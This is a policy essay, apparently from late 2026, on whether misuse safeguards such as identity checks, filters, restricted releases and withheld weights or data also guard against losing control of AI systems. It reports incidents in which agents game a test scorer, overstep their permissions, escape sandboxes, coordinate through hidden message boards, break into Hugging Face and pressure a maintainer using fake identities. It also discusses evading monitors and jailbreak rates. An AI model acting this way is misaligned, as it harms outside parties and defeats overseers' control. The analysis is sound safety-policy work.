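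Its section on crime has the same focus. It directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into or damage computers. That could deter a hacker, but it would do little about an agent that breaks into a system unprompted, because no person would have decided to commit the crime.

The government has intervened more forcefully than the order suggests. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that in June it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before making them available. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9. Export controls limit access, and the Dutch government had used them in much the same way on the H5N1 manuscript.

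On August 4 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the meeting led to a new voluntary framework. The White House did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether officials added anything about loss of control. A critic quoted in Fortune objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

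Mingyan (Iris) Liu makes a related criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), pointing out that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, and that there are no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu wants federally funded research centers to act as independent assessors and NIST, the government's standards institute, to publish criteria for partners.

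Both changes would help the order achieve its existing goals. Trusted partners get early access to a model that is unusually good at hacking, so it matters a great deal who they are. But Liu leaves those goals unchanged, and an independent assessor who measures only cyber capability would still not look for misalignment.

### The "super intelligence" order and accord

Trump signed two documents about "super intelligence" on September 29, 2026. One was an executive order that directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, reports and websites, according to Webindia123's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* (2026) and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

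The order's use of "superintelligence" is misleading for anyone who knows the literature on AI risk, where the word usually means a system that far outperforms people. For now the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so it covers ordinary systems as well as frontier ones. Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, calls the immediate change "linguistic". The order creates no duty concerning loss of control, but it gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition to Congress. That definition could matter if later safety laws use the term.

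The other document, a joint accord, deals more with safety. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives much of the wording.

Each company agrees to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

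The reported wording doesn't use the phrase "loss of control", but it covers part of the problem. Monitoring alignment means checking for misalignment, and hacking "in unintended ways" describes an agent that goes beyond its instructions, which a rule about malicious customers would not cover. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the wording to four recent cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models got out of their environments.

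The accord does not specify what a company should do differently about each risk. It mentions alignment in the same sentence as cyber, biological and chemical threats, so a company could read it as a promise to watch for misalignment mainly in those areas. The same team, auditor and committee handle both risks. That could work well if they include people who understand both, but the accord doesn't require that expertise.

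The accord covers training, which is a strength because checks begin before release. "Deployment" could include internal deployment, though the accord doesn't say so explicitly. The reporting rule is weaker because reports go to the company's own board. A company could therefore comply fully without telling the government or the public that an agent had escaped from a test.

Better reporting inside companies could still help. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems. A board committee that hears directly from safety staff and auditors would make such warnings harder to ignore, if it is willing to overrule the executives. The accord would also improve on any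 company framework that gave internal auditors no role.

None of the accord's measures are enforceable. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

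### Microsoft's proposal

In December 2026 Microsoft, which develops AI and sells the computing power to run it, proposed treating the two risks more distinctly. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for separate measures to prevent misuse and to keep people in control, and for testing and incident response that serve both purposes. It cites "loss-of-control incidents" in the previous six months as one reason to act.

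The measures against misuse are customer checks, modeled on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. Companies would identify who is getting very large amounts of computing power or special access to risky capabilities, and who ultimately controls that access. They would then watch for signs that a customer was evading the rules or causing serious harm, or that someone else had taken over the account.

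The measures for human control apply to AI agents. Every agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions it needs for its task. Controls outside the model would enforce those limits and keep records that others could verify. Each of the most consequential systems would also have a "safety brake" that someone outside it could use to pause, isolate or shut it down.

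Microsoft also wants graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research with little human direction, because these systems could build more capable successors without meaningful oversight. Such limits depend on what a system does, so they could apply inside a company that doesn't plan to release anything. The table compares the proposal with the American measures that treat the two risks most clearly.

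| | Is loss of control named? | What triggers a duty? | Is internal deployment covered? | What must companies report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Being a large frontier developer | Yes | Their safety framework, to the public, and critical incidents within 15 days |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Nothing; developers may volunteer models that pass a cyber threshold | Only if the developer volunteers a model | Nothing |
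| September accord | Not by name, but it covers alignment and unintended hacking | Training or deploying a frontier model | Not explicitly, though it covers training | The results of controls and audits, to a board committee |
| Microsoft's proposal | Yes | Varies: customer access, an agent's activity, or a planned release | Yes, for limits on autonomous AI research | Defined critical incidents |

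Some of the duties Microsoft proposes would be the same for both risks. The government would have to test the most advanced models before release and could impose further conditions or restrictions. Incident rules would depend on severity. Companies would have to report defined critical incidents, but could share near misses and warning signs through protected channels. Those channels address a problem from the select agent program, where some laboratories said that fear of punishment could discourage reporting. They would help with honest mistakes under either risk, whether the mistake allowed a theft or an AI agent's escape.

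The two sets of safeguards would also overlap in practice. Narrow permissions limit both the damage from a misaligned agent and what a criminal can do with a hijacked one. If a customer lies successfully about who they are, an agent's permissions and the safety brake may still limit the harm. But the identity check does little if a legitimate customer's agent starts to act on its own, so the company will also need controls on the agent itself.

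The safety brake is probably the hardest part to get right, because someone has to notice the problem before using it, and an AI system that is undermining human control may be hiding what it does. Microsoft tries to address this by putting monitoring and enforcement outside the model and testing the brake in advance. These precautions are sensible, but a test on a cooperative system would not show whether the brake works on one that is trying to evade it.

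## Do limits on who may use an AI model address loss of control?

Access limits mostly control who can use a model and what they can ask it to do. They can prevent misuse, but they do little about a model that causes harm while an authorized person is running it. Two incidents in July 2026 were of this kind. In the larger one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and the model mainly responsible had no customers.

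Some access limits can still help with loss of control. Securing model weights helps guard against a thief, a disloyal employee or a model that tries to copy itself. Filters and monitoring designed for customers can also catch a misbehaving agent if the developer runs them on its own tests.

### How the limits work

The simplest limit is an identity check. The developer asks customers to prove who they are, and may also ask where they work and why they want the model. On November 30, 2026, for example, Anthropic opened its Mythos 5.2 model to verified US public-sector security teams (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). An attacker with a stolen identity may pass such a check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds in *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that identity checks raise privacy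 concerns and can exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

A trusted-user program gives approved customers abilities that other customers don't get. OpenAI runs one called Trusted Access for Cyber, for people who defend computer systems. It added Hugging Face to the program after the July incident, according to an update to its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026).

Filters check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Many are themselves AI models, trained to estimate how likely text is to be harmful. Anthropic's public release of Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 included safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions. An attacker can sometimes get past a filter by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it across several accounts. Filters also block some legitimate scientists' requests.

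A developer can also restrict a release to selected organizations, usually planning to widen access as it gains confidence in its safeguards. Finally, it can secure the weights by encrypting them and limiting which employees and computers can reach them. OpenAI did both for the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, but only after the incident.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

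Anthropic combined several of these limits for Claude Mythos Preview, which was its most capable model when it appeared in April 2026 and much better at hacking than earlier ones. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave access to a consortium of technology companies through an initiative called Project Glasswing. On June 2, Anthropic announced an expansion to around 200 organizations in more than 15 countries. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

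A week later Anthropic split its next release in two. It released Fable 5 to the public with the safeguards on, and gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release.

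US export controls blocked access to Mythos 5 over national security concerns, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). In late June, officials allowed Anthropic to provide the model to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported.

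The restricted release probably helped against misuse, since it gave Anthropic time to build safeguards and gave defenders a chance to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It may also have helped a little with loss of control, because a rogue agent can't exploit a repaired flaw either. But choosing careful customers doesn't change how a model behaves. A month later, during a test run by a government safety institute, Mythos 5 attacked people who weren't part of the test.

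### Attackers, insiders and the model itself

The table compares how well each limit works against an outside attacker, an authorized insider who means harm, and a misaligned model.

| Limit | Outside attacker | Authorized insider | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Help, unless the attacker has a stolen identity | Little help, because the insider passes | Almost no help, because the model isn't a customer |
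| Trusted-user programs | Help by withholding the riskiest abilities | Little help, and approved users may face fewer filters | Little help, and fewer filters may be running |
| Filters | Help, though attackers can disguise requests | Help if they cover staff and approved users | Help if they cover internal use |
| Restricted release | Helps by leaving fewer ways in | Little help against people at approved organizations | Helps if the model runs less or under closer watch |
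| Security for weights | Helps against theft | Helps if no employee can copy the weights alone | Helps against self-copying, but not against other harm |

Identity checks do little about a misaligned model because they assess the customer rather than the model. An honest security engineer can pass the check and still start an agent that does something nobody asked for. Background checks in biology likewise failed to prevent some accidents, such as when vetted scientists shipped H5N1 by mistake. They also struggled with insider threats, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that vetting may not reliably predict whether someone will later turn malicious.

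Identity checks at other companies might hinder an agent that has already escaped, because it would need accounts to rent computers or send messages. In the July incidents, however, OpenAI's agents got around such checks by using login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online, and Mythos 5 did so by inventing fake identities.

Unlike limits on who may use a model, securing the weights protects the model files without requiring anyone to judge a person's character. A foreign spy, a bribed employee and a model trying to copy itself would all have to get the same files out of the developer's systems. Blocking all three matters because a developer can't shut down a copy running on someone else's computers. But a model that is good enough at hacking may defeat weight security. Securing the weights also doesn't stop a model from causing harm over a network while its weights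 stay where they are, which is how the agents reached Hugging Face.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The models ran as agents in an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service.

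Most of the trouble came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that played a smaller part.

The first signs appeared in May, during training, when agents stuck on their tasks began using the shared service to leave notes for one another. By May 26, some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both activities in late May, but the leaders who handled a later security alert did not know how significant the notes were.

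On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. The shared service crashed on July 4, and after a second alert on July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the flaws it had found. It resumed the hacking tests on July 7.

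By the next day, agents had set up a new message board and got back onto the internet. On July 10 one of them found and shared login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between July 11 and 13 the agents used credentials like these and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

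Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. On July 19, eight days after the break-in began, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. That same day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20, told Hugging Face, and made the connection public on July 21.

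OpenAI gave two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, mostly from July 7 to 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board in that period and 700 joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours of meeting on the message board, they had found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They expected that the automatic scorer might reject answers obtained this way, and the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the attack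 as an elaborate cover-up. The cover-up was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer.

Hard tasks and long working times made the behavior worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking." Others recognized that the attack might be unauthorized but carried on.

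The incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", did not meet the strict definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI was able to shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing. But for more than a week, nobody in a position to stop them knew they were attacking another company.

### What access limits could have done

Limits on customers could not have prevented most of this. No one outside OpenAI could use the prototype, which is already the tightest release restriction possible. The employees who ran the tests had permission to run them, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong.

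Limits on the agents themselves were more relevant than limits on who could use them. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the shared service, and they used it to create the first message board without exploiting any flaw. Microsoft later proposed giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, which would have made the notes easier to trace and perhaps to block. That might not have been enough, because OpenAI stopped giving new runs the shared credential on July 5 and 6, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate.

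After the incident, OpenAI shut down the runs it knew of that used this family of models and locked the weights, both by July 23. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the prototype. These access limits directly addressed loss of control, because a model can't act if no one can run it. But they depended on OpenAI knowing where every copy was, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Limits on who may use a model can't be enforced on a copy missing from the inventory, just as storage rules couldn't be enforced on the forgotten smallpox vials found at NIH.

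### Would the safeguards for customers have worked?

OpenAI's main reply is that the models were running without protections it uses in its public products. It later tested several of these on the ExploitGym tasks or on records of the incident:

- Its filters against dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe.
- The standard instructions and software around ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by as much as 100 times or more.
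- A second AI model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it checked.
- The system that now monitors the agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

These results make it likely that running customer safeguards internally would have helped, but they don't establish how much. OpenAI ran the tests itself, called some of the results preliminary, and already knew what kind of behavior to look for. METR and Redwood did not check the claims, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

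The filters are probably the least useful of the four in this setting. ExploitGym's tasks require hacking, so a hacking filter would flag an agent attacking its assigned target as well as one attacking Hugging Face. If the filter blocked both, OpenAI could not measure the models' full ability. If it only raised alerts, staff would have to find the few that mattered among many false alarms. The reviewing model and the reasoning monitor are better suited because they can assess whether an action goes beyond the task. Using them means treating the model as a possible source of harm, much as Shah and colleagues recommend when they describe it as an untrusted insider.

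Someone also has to act on an alert. OpenAI's staff received a real warning on June 27 and let the test continue. The company has since changed its rules so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. These rules limit how the company's own staff may run a model, and they would apply even to a model with no customers.

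### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had a similar problem the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes a hacking test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took actions on the real internet that went beyond the test and affected real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

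In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped the tests within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a closed environment. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters, which it could do as a trusted testing partner. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. But the mistake doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because they sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

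Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. AISI researchers recreated the situation in a simulated environment to test whether the model could be excused for thinking the people were part of the simulation, and found the excuse weak. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often did reason that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

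The AISI incident is stronger evidence about trusted-user programs than the OpenAI incident, because an outside organization was using the model with the developer's approval. AISI is about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find, and its good intentions did not prevent the attack. Its approval also let it run the model without the usual filters. A developer that lifts filters for trusted users needs some other protection against the model, whether or not testing for misuse creates hazards of its own.

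AISI drew much the same lesson. It now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. In a follow-up post, AISI (2026) argued that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### Rules for models behind closed doors

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover both public releases and "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors."

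In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) blame the summer's incidents on badly designed experiments, which caused harm before any third party had access to the models. Better test environments might have contained OpenAI's agents, but MacCarthy and Beier doubt that any environment can reliably hold a sufficiently capable model that is trying to get out. They also expect voluntary caution to fail, because a company that slows down alone could fall permanently behind its competitors. They therefore want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific standards for AI research.

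Their description fits OpenAI's prototype well. It is less accurate about the other models, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on July 9 and more than 100 organizations were allowed to use Mythos 5. AISI was also a third party. A law covering only what developers do with unreleased models would therefore have applied to most of the Hugging Face incident but to none of AISI's tests. A law might work better if it applied based on the conditions of use, such as running a highly capable agent with its filters off, regardless of who runs it or whether the model is on sale.

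A reasonable reply to this criticism is that fewer users should mean fewer chances for a system to act badly, and opportunity is one of the conditions for active loss of control. A small group is also easier to watch. The Frontier Model Forum notes that monitoring becomes harder as access expands, and it lists as one option starting with a few closely monitored users and looking for problems before a wider release. If OpenAI had released its prototype to millions of people before discovering how it behaved, the damage could have been much worse.

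But the number of users is a poor measure of how many chances a model has to overstep. OpenAI's prototype had no outside users, yet more than a thousand agents found the message board in a week. Some of them had far more time to reason than the company's customers can buy, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join in. Even a few runs can be enough for a model to overstep. Mythos 5 did so in 21% of its runs at AISI. If each run carried that risk independently, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of at least one such case. The real runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones, and AISI can't yet say how common the behavior is under other conditions.

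Restricting a model's release is a sensible precaution while its tendencies are unknown, provided that the few people who can use it don't run it with weaker protections than the public would get. Limiting how many agents run at once, how long they work and what they can access would reduce the opportunity for loss of control more directly than limiting who may use the model.

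## Does withholding AI research, data and model weights address loss of control?

Limiting who may use a model doesn't change what it can do. A developer can also withhold the research findings, training data and weights that other people would need to build or run the model themselves. Withholding findings or weights keeps them from people who might misuse them, but it does little to keep the model under the developer's own control. Removing dangerous material from the training data can do more, because a model that never learned a skill can't use it, whether at a user's request or on its own initiative. In the most prominent recent attempt, however, the model kept most of the targeted skill.

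### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the next two versions in May and August, and the largest nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied the model under agreements with OpenAI.

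OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but described the model well enough for others to reproduce it. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version, partly to show how easy this was. A student in Munich also reproduced the model but decided not to publish it after talking with other researchers.

OpenAI saw people discussing misuse on public forums but found little sign of anyone attempting it. This doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed, since governments and skilled criminal groups are much harder to observe.

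OpenAI's delay in releasing the larger versions of GPT-2 could not have guarded against loss of control, because all four versions already existed and OpenAI's staff could run them. Running GPT-2 was harmless because it only produced text, but running a capable agent might not be.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, used the GPT-2 dispute to ask when publishing research makes misuse more likely. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication helps attackers most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. The answer also depends on whether defenders already knew about the problem, how many people would work on a solution, whether one exists and how easily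 it can spread.

Disclosing a software flaw usually improves security, because programmers can often fix the flaw within weeks and many computers install the fix automatically. AI misuse is often harder to defend against because it exploits social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update will stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that a significant fraction of AI publications would make security worse. They did not count other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, which could still outweigh the harm.

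AI has since weakened the case for disclosure even in software, because publishing a fix can help attackers if users have to wait for it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet sent to users. With about $1,000 of computing power, GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws and built an attack that could read the files of anyone who visited a web page.

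### Publishing alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Shevlane and Dafoe do not discuss it, but in an appendix they extend their framework to unintended harm. In that extension, careless developers and users take the place of attackers, and researchers can often fix the technology itself instead of asking society to adapt to it.

Publishing research is more attractive for addressing loss of control than for addressing misuse. A remedy for misalignment mainly has to reach the few companies that train the most capable models, and those companies have the expertise to apply it. If one of them keeps a good method secret, its competitors' models remain more dangerous than necessary. The case for publishing is probably clearest for accounts of failures. After OpenAI explained how its agents had used a shared credential to leave each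 other notes, other developers could check their own test environments for the same weakness.

Methods are harder to judge because some also improve capabilities. Suppose researchers discover why agents lose track of their instructions during long tasks. Developers might use the discovery to keep agents within their permissions or to build agents that work alone for weeks. A company in the Goldilocks zone could build the more capable agent without having the staff to monitor it.

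A published method might also help a misaligned model. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that attackers can use a detection system to learn how to evade it. Models learn from published text, so a later agent could learn what to avoid from a paper that describes exactly how a company monitors its agents. Biology research doesn't carry this risk, because pathogens can't learn from papers. It is unclear how much this risk matters in practice, but it is a reason to withhold some monitoring details even if no human would misuse them.

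Developers could share withheld details only with each other. In the H5N1 dispute, nobody had a system for deciding who should see the withheld methods. Choosing recipients should be easier when only a few companies need the information, although those companies have commercial reasons not to share it.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried withholding data from its own model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the open-weight model in October 2026 and published the weights in November for anyone to download.

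During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

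It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and had three attempts per task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
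| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, with the hacking data left in | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The effect may have been modest partly because the new model is K3 with further training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains. The removal probably did not affect what K3 had already learned. General coding skill also helps with hacking, and Moonshot did not want to remove it.

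Moonshot's stated aim was also limited. It did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A model can meet that standard and still be very dangerous if closed models are more dangerous. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorized actions in AISI's July tests.

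### How removing a capability differs from limiting access

Access limits restrict who can use a model's dangerous skills, but the model still has them. If a developer succeeds in removing a skill by removing the relevant training data, it can't be used by a thief, an approved customer or a misaligned model acting on its own. Data removal is therefore one of the few measures designed against misuse that also directly reduce the risk of losing control.

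In August 2026, Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, escaped a test environment in the UK by exploiting a configuration flaw, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Constantin reports that it was looking for the test's answers online. No user had asked it to escape, so a filter on users' requests would not have stopped it. A model with weaker hacking skills might not have found a way out.

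But an agent can cause harm without advanced hacking. K3 scored only 33.3% on Moonshot's test and still escaped. In the July incidents, agents also relied on exposed login credentials and fake identities. An agent with internet access can look up some of what its training left out. Removing data reduces the ways a model can do harm, but it doesn't make the model less likely to attempt it.

A removed capability may also come back. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the model did poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect people. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model improved after researchers trained it on some of those viruses. Someone with the weights, the right data and enough computing power could try to restore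 a removed hacking ability in the same way. A misaligned agent would find this harder because it would have to obtain those things unnoticed, so removing a capability may protect for longer against the model itself than against a determined attacker.

### Tiered controls on pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues want to stop the most dangerous biological data from reaching most AI developers at all. They note that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, and they propose five levels:

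| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Most biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Genome sequences |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump to people, change hosts, survive outdoors or evade detection | Tests of which animals a virus can infect |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people transmissible, deadly or resistant to immunity and treatment | Laboratory measurements of those properties |
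| 4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Sequences of variants known to spread more easily |

Level 0 data would stay unrestricted. Higher levels would have stricter controls, such as identity checks and records of who used the data. Approved scientists would work with especially sensitive data in a "trusted research environment", where they run their code on the data and can take out only results that have passed a check. The environment should also prevent them from exporting the weights of models trained on high-hazard data. The proposal focuses on newly created data. Officials would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen during an outbreak.

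Bloomfield and colleagues aim to limit deliberate and accidental misuse, not to address misaligned AI, but their controls would still affect it. A general-purpose agent that had never seen the restricted data would probably be worse at designing a pathogen, whether it was following a terrorist's instructions or pursuing an aim of its own. However, models trained on that data inside a secure environment would have this ability, so safety would depend on containing them.

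Data controls may also fail to limit capabilities. Some models already use a virus's genetic sequence to predict how well it will thrive, without the laboratory measurements in levels 3 and 4. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if future models can infer dangerous properties from unrestricted data.

### The case for withholding weights

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. The developer can't recall the copies, see how people use them or make anyone install a better filter. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

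Some open-weight models have weak safeguards to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But according to NIST, British and American government testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

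A developer can at least test for the worst case before release. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes training the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "high" threshold for biological risk. This kind of test is useful against misuse because it estimates what an attacker could do with the model, but it provides much less evidence about what the model might do unprompted.

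Developers cannot recall open weights, which also matters for loss of control. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped the runs it knew of and locked the weights. Moonshot could not do that if people found that K3.1 Pro behaves the same way, because each user would have to hear about the problem and decide to stop. An escaped agent running on an open-weight model also would not need to steal its own weights, because it could download them.

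Even so, withholding weights doesn't make a model any safer to run, as OpenAI's unreleased prototype showed.

### The case for openness

Open weights let outside researchers study misalignment without a developer's permission. They can retrain a model to see what makes it misbehave, examine its internal activity, and repeat the experiment years later on the same model.

Research on emergent misalignment shows how access to a model's weights affects what researchers can study. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code and found that some gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. They found this in GPT-4o, which they retrained through an OpenAI service, and in an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the discovery did not strictly require open weights. Later that year, Anna Soligo and colleagues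 used an open-weight model to identify a pattern of internal activity behind such behavior, and greatly reduced the behavior by removing the pattern. They could not have done this through OpenAI's service, because customers could not see a model's internal activity.

Developers can instead give selected researchers access to closed models, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2. METR and Redwood Research learned a lot about the Hugging Face attack from transcripts alone, but OpenAI's terms kept them from assessing its safeguards. Researchers who can download a model don't have to accept such terms.

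The benefits of openness don't require publishing the most capable models. Researchers can learn a lot from weaker models that pose little danger, though some behavior, such as a long attack involving hundreds of agents, may appear only in stronger ones. Developers could keep much of the research value at lower risk by publishing a weaker model after a worst-case test and giving independent researchers secure access to the internals of stronger models. This approach would work only if developers could not veto unwelcome findings.

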